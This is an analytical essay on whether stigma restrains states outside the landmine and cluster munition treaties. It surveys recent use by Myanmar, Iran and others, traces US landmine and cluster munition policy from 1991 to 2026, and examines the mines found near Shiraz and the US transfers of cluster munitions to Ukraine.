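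A government that refrains from using mines may be giving up something it thinks it needs. In December 2001, after gunmen attacked India's parliament, India and Pakistan massed their armies along the border and both openly laid huge numbers of mines. India alone laid about two million. No war followed, but the mines killed and injured hundreds of Indian soldiers and villagers.

By 2010 the Monitor could confirm new mine use by only one government, Myanmar's. Libya and Syria laid mines in 2011 when uprisings threatened their rulers, and Israel added some on the Golan Heights the same year, but in the late 2010s Myanmar's was again the only government confirmed to be laying them. *Landmine Monitor 2024 Major Findings* (2024), published by the merged mine and cluster munition campaigns (ICBL-CMC), found new use by Myanmar, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The 2026 edition found new use by the same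 four and by Ukraine, according to the Associated Press.

Myanmar has used mines every year since the Monitor began, and far more since the army seized power in February 2021. Photographs reviewed by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines show that armed groups captured army mines every month from January 2022 to August 2025, in virtually every part of the country. Soldiers have forced villagers to walk ahead of them through mined areas. In January 2024, soldiers reportedly demanded about $700 from a farmer whose cow had stepped on a mine. Armed groups fighting the army also lay mines. Myanmar recorded 1,891 casualties from mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, the most of any country for the third year running.

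North Korea and Iran use mines mainly to control their borders. North Korean troops have been laying them along the line with South Korea since late 2023. They have lost some of their own men to accidental explosions. They have also been laying mines along the Chinese border, which South Korean campaigners say are meant to stop defectors and smugglers. People living along Iran's borders with Afghanistan and Pakistan blame the Revolutionary Guard for mines there that have killed fuel carriers and farm workers.

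### Cluster munitions

At least 15 countries exported more than 50 types of cluster munitions to at least 60 others, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the latest Monitor. More than 90 countries had stocks, totalling over a billion submunitions. Members of the convention have destroyed less than a fifth of these. Even allowing for what armies have fired or scrapped, most of the rest must belong to countries outside the convention, few of which publish figures.

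Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which has joined the convention, all used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). Cluster munitions were also used in northern Mali, a member of the convention, but researchers could not establish who used them.

In February 2011, Thailand fired artillery shells containing submunitions into Cambodia during a border clash, the first confirmed use anywhere since the Convention on Cluster Munitions took effect. Two months later, its ambassador in Geneva admitted the use to the Cluster Munition Coalition and defended it as necessary and proportionate. Thailand had attended some of the Oslo Process meetings, and for years afterwards it talked about joining the convention. When fighting broke out on the same border in 2025, its forces used cluster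 munitions again.

Israel accused Iran of firing a ballistic missile with a cluster warhead in June 2025. UN News (2025) reported the allegation, citing that year's Monitor. In 2026 Iran repeatedly fired such weapons into Israel, and the Monitor lists it as a confirmed user. Myanmar has dropped home-made cluster bombs from aircraft since about 2022, and its targets have included schools in rebel areas.

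The nine countries with signs of recent production include China, India, Israel, Myanmar and South Korea. Israel has reversed course most clearly. It announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but in September 2025 it agreed to make them for the United States under a three-year contract. North Korea tested ballistic missiles with cluster warheads twice in April 2026, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition (2026), and Russian forces in Ukraine have used North Korean cluster munitions. Poland and Romania, members of NATO and the European Union, are also producing cluster munitions.

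It is harder to tell whether Israel has used cluster munitions recently. Nicolo Scarpat, a researcher for the Monitor, said in The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) that Israel had been accused of using them in Lebanon and Palestine since 2023, and that Israel or the United States had been accused of using them in Iran in 2026. His team could not verify any of these allegations. Allegations that Pakistan used them in strikes in Afghanistan also remain unconfirmed.

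### Bower's argument

Richard Price had explained why so many governments joined the Ottawa Treaty. Adam Bower, another political scientist, studied the governments that refused. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2015), he disputed the common assumption that a treaty can achieve little if the strongest states reject it.

His argument starts from the fact that the Ottawa Treaty is part of a much larger legal order, which includes the duty to spare civilians, the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and the practice of justifying military conduct in legal terms. China, India and Israel reject the treaty but accept that order. They helped make some of its rules, rely on it in their own disputes, and want other governments to regard them as members in good standing.

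States outside the mine treaty are in an awkward position once most of the world has declared that mines violate principles everybody shares. They don't want to reject those principles, and they can't easily treat the treaty as a private contract among other states, because its members say it expresses a duty to civilians everywhere. So they endorse the humanitarian aim and argue that special reasons make their own mines an exception.

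After the government has talked this way for some years, it finds open use embarrassing, so it denies or hides what its soldiers do. It then starts to restrict what it does with the weapons, because each limit makes its public position easier to defend. It may end exports, accept the milder rules of the CCW, or confine mines to marked fields on a border. Bower claimed that a treaty could change what outsiders said and some of what they did even if they never consented to it, though he did not claim that they would end up complying in full.

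Votes at the United Nations support Bower's point about language. The General Assembly has voted every year since 1997 on a resolution promoting the Ottawa Treaty. Abstentions peaked at 23 in 2002 and 2003 and were down to 14 in 2024, when 173 states voted in favour. China, an early abstainer, has voted yes since 2005. Singapore also votes yes, while arguing that a blanket ban may do more harm than good. When India, Pakistan, South Korea, Cuba, Egypt and Iran abstained in 2024, they said, much as Bower would expect, that they supported the treaty's humanitarian aims but had unique security needs.

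Such votes can mislead, however. Myanmar has supported the resolution since 2022 despite its army's conduct, but the ambassador who cast those votes was appointed by the elected government that the army overthrew. States can also begin to oppose the norm openly. In 2023 Russia became the first country to vote against the mine resolution, and it did so again in 2024. In December 2025 the United States voted against the parallel resolution on cluster munitions for the first time.

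The evidence that these states then restrict what they do is much weaker. India says it shares the treaty's goals but has ordered 700,000 new mines. South Korea's long pause in production fits Bower's account, but its plans for the 2030s do not. Export moratoria fit best, but most came before the treaty, so they cannot have resulted from years of talking in its terms.

India, Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and China have all accepted the CCW's revised protocol on mines, and the Monitor lists none of them as a current user. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar have accepted no treaty rules on mines, and all three are laying them. We would expect something like this if Bower is right, because the wider legal order can only influence governments that care about their place in it. But a government that expects to lay mines freely also has good reason to avoid the protocol, so we cannot tell from this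 pattern whether the decision about the protocol or the decision about using mines came first.

### What a denial is worth

Lawyers have long treated some excuses for breaking a rule as support for it. In its 1986 judgment on American intervention in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends a breach by citing an exception within the rule, whether or not the exception justifies what it did. A government that thought it was free to act would not need the exception.

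A flat denial is weaker evidence than an excuse of that kind. A non-party that says "we laid no mines" shows only that it expects some audience to disapprove, not that it accepts the treaty as binding. That is some evidence of stigma, but a denial is very easy to make. To tell whether stigma has changed what a government does, one has to look for something the government gave up.

A state that keeps quiet about using mines might have done so even without the stigma. Armies hide minefields because hidden mines work better, and governments also deny breaking other rules when admitting it would embarrass them. The 2025 dispute between Thailand and Cambodia shows how hard it is to tell why a government denies laying mines, although both countries belong to the Ottawa Treaty. After Thai patrols stepped on mines that July, Thailand accused Cambodia of planting new ones and formally requested clarification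 through the UN Secretary-General, as the treaty allows. Cambodia replied that the mines were old and lay on its own territory. A mine specialist who examined photographs thought the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most.

Thailand and Cambodia both argued as though newly laid mines would be a disgrace. But laying mines on a neighbour's patrol route is also a hostile act under ordinary international law, so Cambodia would have had reason to deny it even without the Ottawa Treaty. Despite its indignation over mines, Thailand used cluster munitions in the same conflict.

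A government's silence about a disputed weapon is also more informative when it talks openly about its other weapons. An army that announces its artillery strikes but will not discuss its mines probably fears the reaction to mines in particular. North Korea's army says nothing about any of its operations, so its silence about mines is not evidence of that fear.

South Korea offers better evidence because its officials used to answer campaigners' questions. For several years they said on record that the country was making no mines, which would have embarrassed them if it had been false. In 2025, with a new mine in development, they did not reply. This may have been a clerical oversight. If it was deliberate, somebody preferred silence both to lying and to admitting the plan, which suggests that they expected the admission to do some harm. That prospect has not stopped the project.

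Myanmar's army admitted using mines. In July 2019 a defence official told the Monitor that the army laid them where soldiers were few or under harassment, and around infrastructure such as microwave towers, and that it warned nearby villages. This account made the practice sound limited and showed concern for civilians. Within two years the army was fighting for its survival and laying mines across the country. State media now blame "terrorist" groups when a mine injures a villager. The generals evidently think it useful to associate their enemies with mines, even though the army still uses them.

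Accusations by non-parties can reveal more than their denials. Israel, which has itself used cluster munitions in Lebanon, publicised Iran's use of a cluster warhead in 2025. South Korea, which keeps its own mines, resumed loudspeaker broadcasts across the border in July 2024 that drew attention to North Korea's new minelaying. Neither government would have done this unless it thought people would see the weapon as discreditable. This is decent evidence that the stigma exists outside the treaties, but it doesn't show that either accuser would hold back if it needed the weapon.

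### Other reasons for holding back

Some generals lost interest in mines, as the support for the ICRC's study showed, but other armies still want them. India and South Korea are paying for new types, and Myanmar's army relies on mines to protect its outposts. If armies had simply stopped wanting mines, nobody should be paying for new types, and states inside and outside the treaty should have dropped them at about the same rate. Low military value may still explain part of the restraint. Armies valued cluster munitions more than mines, and states outside the treaties have been slower to give them up. Nine countries showed signs of new cluster munition production in the latest report, compared with four for mines the year before. This comparison is uncertain because the cluster convention is eleven years younger than the mine treaty and has fifty fewer members, so the stigma behind it may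 also be weaker.

A more damaging possibility is that most non-parties held back only because they had no war to fight. In that case restraint should collapse as soon as one of them faces a serious threat, and it often has. India and Pakistan mined their border within weeks of a crisis. Libya, Syria, Thailand, Iran and Myanmar all used landmines or cluster munitions when fighting began or a regime felt endangered. The Monitor recorded no new mine use by either army when India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025, but that conflict lasted four days, was fought with aircraft, missiles and drones, and involved no attempt by either side to hold ground.

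Still, the absence of war does not explain everything. North Korea was not at war with its neighbours when it began laying new mines, and Iran's border mines seem meant to stop smugglers and infiltrators. Both governments are heavily sanctioned and have few foreign relationships left to damage. One would expect stigma to affect such states least, though they may also just want to seal their borders more than other states do.

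Israel's record is harder to explain by war alone. It has fought in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran since 2023, and the Monitor has not confirmed that it used either weapon. Smaller attacks may have gone unverified, but use on anything like the scale of 2006 in Lebanon would have been very hard to miss. Disapproval at home and abroad may have discouraged use, since Israel's own inquiry into the 2006 war had criticised the army's handling of cluster munitions. Better alternatives may also have played a part, because Israel had control of the air and large supplies of guided bombs. It is difficult to separate the two explanations without some record of how commanders decided.

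Some armies may have switched from older mines to self-destructing ones because the newer kind gave them the same protection, regardless of what campaigners thought. This would explain wealthy armies best. The mines South Korea produced in 2007 and 2011 were self-destructing, and its planned artillery system belongs to the same family. The United States made a similar shift. The explanation fits India poorly, because its Nipun mine is a direct successor to a simple blast mine, and it does not fit Myanmar at all. It also conflicts with Bower's account less than it appears to. The CCW's self-destruct rule for scattered mines came partly from the same public concern about civilians, so a switch to such mines could be the kind of narrowing he had in mind.

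The states that most needed mines may have stayed out of the treaty. If so, comparing members with non-members would reveal little about the treaty's effect, because the two groups differed from the start. Many of the thirteen states that consistently abstained at the United Nations had a tense border or a recent war, which supports this explanation. But it also implies that non-parties should use mines often, and most do not. Of the 35 states outside the treaty, the latest Monitor names four as users of new mines. Some of the others may have felt the stigma, and some may never have had occasion to lay a mine.

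States have also joined and left the treaty as their sense of danger changed. More than a dozen that had voted for the UN resolution from outside the treaty later joined. Estonia and Finland were among them, and both have since left.

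## The United States and landmines

The United States followed most of the Ottawa Treaty's rules for about thirty years without joining it. It last laid anti-personnel mines in large numbers in 1991, stopped exporting them in 1992, and stopped producing them in 1997. But every president who restricted mines kept an exception for Korea, and his successor loosened the rules. Since late 2024 the government has given anti-personnel mines to Ukraine and allowed its own commanders to use them anywhere. In March 2026 American aircraft apparently scattered anti-vehicle mines in Iran.

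### The Gulf War

American forces took more than 2.2 million mines to the Gulf for the 1991 war and used about 118,000 of them, according to *Military Operations* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO. All the mines used were non-persistent, with self-destruct timers set to four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. Nearly all belonged to the Gator system, in which aircraft drop canisters that open and scatter a mix of anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines.

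Landmine Monitor's *United States*, a profile of the country's mine policy, counts the total as anti-personnel mines, but the total also includes anti-vehicle mines. A standard air force Gator canister holds 72 anti-vehicle mines and 22 anti-personnel mines. At that ratio, American forces probably laid fewer than 30,000 anti-personnel mines in the war.

Pilots dropped mines on suspected Iraqi Scud missile transporters and other locations, and Marine artillery fired others to protect a defensive position. GAO found no evidence that the mines had killed Iraqi soldiers, destroyed equipment or restricted anyone's movement. The records were poor, and the Army was not sure whether it had laid two minefields, so the mines may have had effects that nobody recorded.

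Some American commanders had been reluctant to use mines at all. They worried that their own troops might have to cross mined ground, especially as units did not always record or mark where the mines had fallen. More mines and submunitions also failed than expected. The Pentagon claimed that 99.99 percent of its non-persistent mines destroyed themselves on time, but a contractor clearing part of Kuwait found large numbers of dud mines and submunitions. The Pentagon disputed the contractor's report without offering its own figures. The commanders were allowed to use mines but hesitated for military reasons, more than a year before the international campaign for a ban formally began.

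### Exports and production

On 23 October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law suspending exports of anti-personnel mines. Patrick Leahy, the Democratic senator from Vermont who wrote it, became the campaign's most persistent ally in Congress. The United States had exported more than 5.6 million of these mines to 38 countries since 1969, and deminers in at least 28 countries have reported finding American ones. Human Rights Watch notes that the State Department applied the suspension to every anti-personnel mine "regardless of method of delivery", so it covered modern scatterable mines as well as older types that soldiers bury. *U.S. Seeks Global Land Mine Ban* (Kozaryn, 1997), an article for the Pentagon's news service, reports that President Bill Clinton promised in January 1997 to make the export ban permanent.

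Congress had less success restricting the use of mines. In 1996 Leahy used a foreign aid spending law to secure a one-year moratorium on most American use of anti-personnel mines, to start in 1999. The Pentagon objected, and Congress let the president waive the moratorium before it began. Congress kept renewing the law on exports, but presidents decided where American forces could use mines.

US landmine production ended without a ban, and no president formally ruled out new production until 2014. In its last purchase, in 1997, the Pentagon spent $120 million on 450,000 artillery-delivered mines and 13,200 for the Gator system. It had last bought persistent anti-personnel mines in 1990. It had little need for more, with a stockpile that Human Rights Watch (2001) put at over 11 million anti-personnel mines, the third largest in the world.

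### Five policies from 1998 to 2022

The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, counts seven statements of American landmine policy since 1996. These five did most to set the rules before 2025:

| Policy | Where American forces could use anti-personnel mines | New production | Joining the treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1998, Clinton | Persistent types in Korea only; a phase-out of other types outside Korea by 2003 | Allowed | By 2006, if alternatives were ready |
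| 2004, Bush | Non-persistent types anywhere; persistent types in Korea only, until 2010 | Allowed, non-persistent only | Rejected |
| 2014, Obama | Korea only | Banned | An eventual aim |
| 2020, Trump | Non-persistent types anywhere | Allowed, non-persistent only | Rejected |
| 2022, Biden | Korea only | Banned | An eventual aim |

Clinton's 1998 policy turned the promises he had made after the Oslo conference into a formal plan. The plan depended on the Pentagon finding other weapons to replace landmines, which gave the military an effective veto over joining the treaty.

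The only confirmed American use of an anti-personnel mine since 1991 was in Afghanistan in 2002. Special operations troops used a single mine while waiting for a helicopter to collect them, according to Pentagon records cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026). The government did not disclose this until 2014.

In 2004, George W. Bush's administration abandoned the aim of joining the treaty. It argued that a mine's danger to civilians depended on how long the mine stayed active, so it gave up persistent anti-personnel mines and also persistent anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows. In a 2007 fact sheet, published by Scoop, it complained that the treaty "fails to balance legitimate military requirements with humanitarian concerns". Campaigners replied that soldiers and children alike can still set off a mine with a timer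 while it is active.

Barack Obama's administration began attending the treaty's meetings as an observer in 2009 and spent five years reviewing US landmine policy. In May 2010, 68 senators, one more than the Senate needs to ratify a treaty, wrote to Obama in support of a ban. On 27 June 2014, the last day of a treaty conference in Mozambique, American officials announced that the United States would stop producing and acquiring mines, as Just Security reported. Three months later the White House ruled out using mines anywhere except Korea and promised to destroy any not needed there.

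The Obama policy also prevented the Pentagon from replacing the batteries in its existing mines. Non-persistent mines need batteries, which last about 36 years, so the whole stock would become useless by the early 2030s. This was a bigger concession than the limits on use, because a later president could lift those limits in a day.

In January 2020, reporters learned that Donald Trump planned to cancel the Obama policy, and Leahy asked him to wait. Trump canceled it the next day. The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) attributes the change to "long-term, strategic competition" and cites an internal study completed in 2018. More than 100 members of Congress wrote to object. The Forum on the Arms Trade's *U.S. Landmine Policy* also records public responses from the European Union and officials of seven European governments within two weeks. The Pentagon bought no anti-personnel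 mines while the new, looser policy was in force.

Joe Biden promised during the 2020 campaign to reverse the policy, but he took seventeen months to do it, partly because the Pentagon resisted. In April 2021 a Pentagon spokesman called mines vital. Two days later the American ambassador to the United Nations said that Biden intended to roll the policy back. In June 2021 Leahy, Representative Jim McGovern and 19 other members of Congress wrote to ask for a return to the Obama policy as a first step. In January 2022, 37 organisations called for a ban that also covered Korea.

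Russia's invasion of Ukraine strengthened the campaigners' case. Leahy argued in April 2022 that joining the treaty "would greatly enhance our credibility" in condemning Russian mines. When the administration announced its policy that June, officials contrasted it with Russia's conduct. Besides limiting use, the United States promised that outside Korea it would not help or encourage anyone to do what the treaty forbids, and that it would transfer anti-personnel mines only for detection, clearance or destruction.

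### What the Korean exception covered

Clinton's administration objected that the treaty would prevent American forces from using mines in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy* (2022). But South Korea has been responsible for the existing minefields there since October 1991. The United States cleared the mines around its base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba in 1999, and after that it no longer maintained a minefield anywhere.

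The exception therefore covered mines that American forces might lay in a future war. American officials also worried that the treaty forbids members to help others use mines. If North Korea invaded, an American general would command South Korean troops, who would certainly use them. The exception covered both persistent and non-persistent mines in 1998, but by 2014 only non-persistent ones remained available for use.

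Several retired American officers, including former commanders in Korea, have said that anti-personnel mines would be of little or no military value there. The government has spent more than $2 billion over two decades on weapons that could replace mines. Initial plans for two of these systems, Spider and Scorpion, included an option that let a victim set off the munition, but the Pentagon later said a soldier would have to fire it. The army has used Spider in combat, and the Pentagon cancelled Scorpion.

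The exception for Korea also made the promises to destroy stocks hard to judge. Obama and Biden both promised to destroy any mines not required for the defence of Korea, but neither published the number required. The total stockpile fell from about 10.4 million mines in 2002 to just over three million by 2014, largely because the Pentagon had set older mines aside for destruction. In June 2022 officials still put it at about three million.

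Allies that had joined the treaty did not force the United States to remove its mines from their territory either. In 2001 it was storing 1.7 million anti-personnel mines in twelve foreign countries, five of them treaty members. A Pentagon document from 2010 still listed nearly 1.5 million abroad.

### Mines for Ukraine

Until November 2024, the United States avoided sending Ukraine any mines that the treaty bans. It did supply Claymores, which spray metal fragments in one direction, but the treaty allows these when a soldier fires them by remote control.

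That month the Biden administration agreed to a Ukrainian request for anti-personnel mines. Russian infantry were leading attacks on foot, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said the Ukrainians needed something to slow them down. Officials stressed that the mines were non-persistent and said Ukraine had promised not to use them in populated areas. Ukraine received American anti-personnel mines in November and December, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

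The transfers broke two parts of Biden's policy. The mines were for use in battle, not for detection, clearance or destruction, and the United States was helping Ukraine, a treaty member, do something the treaty forbids. The transfers also broke the export moratorium in place since 1992, as FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, points out. Leahy had retired from the Senate almost two years earlier.

The timers did not solve the problem for Ukraine, because the treaty also bans non-persistent anti-personnel mines. U.S. officials had followed the 2004 and 2020 policies in distinguishing mines that stay active from mines that do not, even though Biden's policy banned both outside Korea. Their insistence on timers and promises suggests they expected criticism. They decided that helping Ukraine hold its lines was worth the criticism.

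### The December 2025 memorandum

Trump cancelled Biden's landmine policy after returning to office. On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum for the Department of War (2025), the administration's new name for the Defense Department, ordering a review and setting interim rules. Under the interim rules:

- American forces face no general geographic limit on using non-persistent mines.
- The senior commanders responsible for each region or mission may authorise use "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", and need only notify the secretary after doing so.
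- The military may develop and buy new non-persistent mines.
- The armed services may destroy only mines that are inoperable or unsafe.

American forces still may not lay persistent mines of either kind. Every mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates it if it fails to do so. The department also says it will follow the CCW's revised mine protocol, which includes warning civilians where circumstances permit, recording minefields and dealing with mines after fighting ends. It will transfer mines only as American law allows.

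Much of the 2025 text repeats the 2020 memorandum, including whole sentences about making the military more lethal and agile. In 2020 the Pentagon said it would continue destroying the persistent mines in its inactive stockpiles. The most important change is that the 2025 rules require it to keep any that still work, even though its forces may not lay them. A later secretary could lift the ban on laying persistent mines by signing a new policy, but would have to restart production to replace any already destroyed.

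Hegseth wanted recommendations for a permanent policy within 90 days, or by early March 2026. He said he expected the policy to have no geographic limits, to leave decisions on use to commanders and to support new "area denial" weapons. The interim rules stay in force until he signs a replacement. On 3 April, Human Rights Watch sent Hegseth a letter, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), asking what the current policy was and whether it had recently changed. An FCNL guide updated after the events in Iran that prompted the letter still described the December memorandum as American policy.

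### The mines near Shiraz

On 26 March 2026, about a month into the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Iranian media published photographs of small metal mines around a village south of Shiraz. The investigative group Bellingcat matched video of at least three of them to the village of Kafari, about two kilometres from the entrance to an underground missile base. Four munitions experts consulted by the *Washington Post* identified the mines in the pictures as anti-vehicle mines from the Gator system.

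The United States is the only country in the war known to have that mine. *Is The U.S. Dropping Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?* (Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway, 2026) considers whether Iran could have planted captured mines or copies as propaganda, but calls it unlikely that Iran had access to any. The location also made military sense, because mobile launchers were still emerging from bases that American aircraft had repeatedly bombed. Mines could damage the launchers or block the heavy machinery needed to reopen the tunnels.

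On 4 April, US Central Command, which was running the American campaign, released photographs of F-16s on a mission two days earlier. The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) identified the weapons under their wings as Gator canisters. The photographs do not show what was inside the canisters or where the pilots dropped them, but together with the mines on the ground, they make American use very likely.

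Iranian state media reported at least one death and several injuries. Dimitri Lascaris, a Canadian journalist who visited with government escorts, photographed a bloodstain where witnesses said a 31-year-old father had died. The mine reacts to the magnetic field of a large vehicle, but it can also explode if someone moves it, and its timer can set it off hours or days after it lands. It is still not an anti-personnel mine under the treaty, because it is designed to respond to a vehicle.

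It is harder to establish whether anti-personnel mines fell there too. The anti-personnel mines in a mixed load have four openings on top, from which tripwires shoot out, while the anti-vehicle mines have flat tops. The published pictures show only flat-topped mines. But Lascaris saw just four mines, and a standard canister holds a mixed load of 94. If he had come across four at random from such a load, all four would have been anti-vehicle mines about a third of the time. The pictures are therefore only weak evidence that the canisters held no anti-personnel mines.

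It is also possible that the Americans used canisters filled only with anti-vehicle mines, which Altman and colleagues note the military has at least tested. If commanders chose these for Iran, that would be better evidence of stigma than most American policy documents, because by then they were free to use anti-personnel mines and the mixed canister was standard. But anti-vehicle mines were the obvious choice for stopping missile launchers, and a planner might have left out anti-personnel mines because they added little.

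Central Command declined to say whether it had used mines. Human Rights Watch sent Hegseth 13 questions, including whether the canisters had held anti-personnel mines and whether anyone had warned the villagers, and asked for answers by 17 April. The 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor does not list the United States among the five governments it found laying anti-personnel mines. That is consistent with the photographs, but it does not show what else was in the canisters.

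By early April Central Command had announced strikes on more than 12,300 targets, so its silence about mines suggests it expected them to attract criticism. It may also have wanted to keep Iranian crews from knowing which roads were safe. But it released the F-16 photographs itself, so it evidently did not try very hard to hide the mines.

### Restrained by stigma, or seldom in need?

American forces have used few landmines since 1991, in large part because they had little military need for them. They mostly attacked or patrolled, and they usually controlled the air. Scattered mines would often have endangered their own troops, as commanders in the Gulf had already feared. From 2004, the Bush policy let them use non-persistent mines anywhere for ten years, while they were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, so a presidential ban cannot explain why they laid none in either country during that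 time.

Fear of a public outcry could still have held them back. Evidence for this would be a record of a commander who asked for mines and was refused because using them would look bad. The available record shows only that some commanders in 1991 were reluctant to use mines for their own reasons.

The treaty cannot explain the earliest restraints, which came before it. American forces last laid large numbers of anti-personnel mines in 1991, the year they also handed over the Korean minefields. The export moratorium followed in 1992 and stopped a trade that had supplied dozens of countries. Campaigners and their allies in Congress had already begun to stigmatise mines, and the moratorium is best understood as an early result of their work. It is unclear why production ended in 1997. The treaty was being negotiated then, but the Pentagon also had millions of mines it had no immediate use for.

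The effect of stigma is clearer in decisions that required the Pentagon to spend money or give up military capability. It spent heavily on alternatives and required soldiers to set off weapons that could have been designed for victims to trigger. It also agreed to let the batteries in its existing mines run down. The Pentagon also wanted better weapons to keep American troops safe, but that alone would not have required it to give up victim activation. The United States still fell well short of the treaty's requirements, since it kept about three million mines and never gave up the right to use them in Korea.

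The limits that depended on a president lasted only as long as he wanted them. Biden's ban on transfers lasted 29 months, until an ally under attack asked for mines. Trump then removed the limits on American use for the second time. The rule against laying persistent mines has lasted through every change since 2004, and the military can follow it easily because it has newer mines to use instead. This is close to what one would expect from Bower's argument about states outside the treaty. The government restricted its use of mines to a form it could defend, while keeping a weapon the treaty bans.

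Keeping the option of using anti-personnel mines will soon cost the United States more. The Pentagon's existing mines will stop working by the early 2030s unless it replaces their batteries. It has bought no new mines since 1997, and its 2023 budget and 2024 budget request included no money for them. The December 2025 memorandum allows it to start buying them again.

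## The United States and cluster munitions

The stigma against cluster munitions seems to have done more to limit what American forces fire than what the government stores, buys and gives away. American forces have made no confirmed cluster munition attack since 2009, and the Pentagon last budgeted money to produce new ones in 2007. On those two measures the United States looks much like a member of the 2008 convention. But it kept its stocks, and since 2023 it has announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine, ordered a new type from Israel, and told Congress it was ready to let Türkiye transfer millions of old submunitions.

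### Iraq and Yemen

The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* lists more than fifteen countries where the United States has used cluster munitions, including Laos, Vietnam, Grenada and Afghanistan. The United States was probably also the world's largest exporter of them, supplying hundreds of thousands to at least 30 countries and other areas.

In 1991 American, British and French aircraft dropped 61,000 cluster bombs, containing some 20 million submunitions, on Iraq and Kuwait, according to The National (2026). In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British forces used nearly 13,000 cluster munitions containing 1.8 to 2 million submunitions, about a tenth as many as in 1991. Stigma can hardly explain the fall, because campaign groups did not found the Cluster Munition Coalition until that November, after the invasion.

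The last reported American cluster munition attack was in Yemen in December 2009. Amnesty International later published photographs showing parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile and unexploded bomblets. The United States kept fighting in Afghanistan for more than a decade afterwards, and also fought in Iraq and Syria. It still had cluster munitions, and no rule stopped commanders from using them. The military need was low, because its opponents were mostly small groups living among civilians and its aircraft carried plenty of guided bombs. No published record shows how much reputation also mattered.

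Decisions about bases and equipment are more informative. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2024) reports that the United States removed its cluster munitions from Norway and Britain in 2010. Both countries had joined the convention, so these allies seem to have gotten a non-party to move its weapons. In 2015, production also began on a new warhead for the army's guided rockets, to replace rockets that scattered submunitions. The new warhead covers an area with 160,000 tungsten fragments and has no submunitions that could fail to explode. The army could have asked for more reliable submunitions, but it chose a design that the convention allows.

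### The 1 percent rule

The United States did not join the convention, and in 2008 the Pentagon adopted its own policy instead. After 2018, American forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded. The armed services therefore had ten years to develop replacements. The policy was based on the view that the danger to civilians was a defect engineers could fix, which most governments at the Dublin negotiations had just rejected.

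Some arithmetic shows what the rule would have achieved. The M864, a 155mm artillery shell that the United States later sent to Ukraine, holds 72 submunitions, so a hundred shells scatter 7,200. The number left on the ground depends on the failure rate:

| Failure rate | Where the figure comes from | Duds from 100 shells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Limit in the 2008 policy | 72 |
| 2.35% | The Pentagon's upper figure for the shells sent to Ukraine | 169 |
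| 6% | Low end of historical data for these submunitions | 432 |
| 14% | High end of the same data | 1,008 |

A hundred shells, each holding 72 bomblets, leave 72 live duds at a 1 percent failure rate and 1,008 at 14 percent. Meeting the 1 percent limit would therefore have made a large difference to people returning to the land, although 72 unexploded bomblets are still enough to keep a farmer out of a field.

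The result depends heavily on which rate is right. The Pentagon says the tests behind its figure are classified. The historical rates can rise further in combat because of wind, soft soil or dense vegetation. A weapon that meets the 1 percent limit at a proving ground could far exceed it in war, as the Israeli M85 did in Lebanon.

Congress also limited exports. According to Onmanorama's *Iran uses cluster munitions amid Israel attacks* (2026), a US government inquiry found in 2007 that Israel had probably broken its export agreements by dropping American-made cluster bombs among Lebanese villages the year before. Congress has included a moratorium on exports in the defence budget every year since 2009. The United States continued to sell types it said failed less than 1 percent of the time, including to Saudi Arabia until it halted those deliveries in 2016.

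Replacements came slowly, and in 2017 the first Trump administration postponed the 1 percent limit indefinitely. Its policy lets the armed services keep using the older weapons until they have enough of the safer kind. The Pentagon described cluster munitions as legitimate weapons with clear military value. In The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026), William Hartung, a researcher on the arms industry, said one argument for keeping them was that they clear more of an area in a ground war with massed artillery.

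The Pentagon followed its own rule on cluster munitions for nine years, while the rule required no changes to its existing stocks. It abandoned the rule about a year before the use of those stocks would have been banned. Joe Biden restored most of Barack Obama's limits on landmines in 2022 but left the 2017 cluster munition policy in place.

### Shells for Ukraine

On 7 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine cluster munitions. It had announced six more transfers by October 2024. Three of the seven were of 155mm shells, and two were of ATACMS ballistic missiles, which carry either 950 or 300 submunitions depending on the version. The administration did not specify the types in the last two, and it never disclosed how many weapons it sent in any of the seven.

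By the Pentagon's own figure, the shells could fail at more than twice the rate the 2008 policy would have allowed. The administration bypassed the export moratorium by using the Foreign Assistance Act, which lets a president provide such aid after determining that it is "vital to the security interests of the United States" and notifying Congress.

Biden publicly justified sending cluster shells by saying that Ukraine was running out of ammunition and needed them until factories could make enough ordinary shells. Officials added that Russia was already using cluster munitions and that Ukraine had promised in writing not to fire them into towns. They also said they had put off the decision for as long as they could. Ukraine had been asking for months, so the risk of criticism may have delayed approval, although the administration was also slow to approve several other weapons that carried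 no such stigma.

Leaders of at least 22 countries, including 11 NATO allies such as Britain, Canada, France and Germany, expressed concern about the US transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine. Their objections did not stop the transfers, and the Cluster Munition Coalition does not report that any of these countries imposed further consequences on the United States. Most of them also wanted Ukraine to hold its lines, which made it awkward to do more than object.

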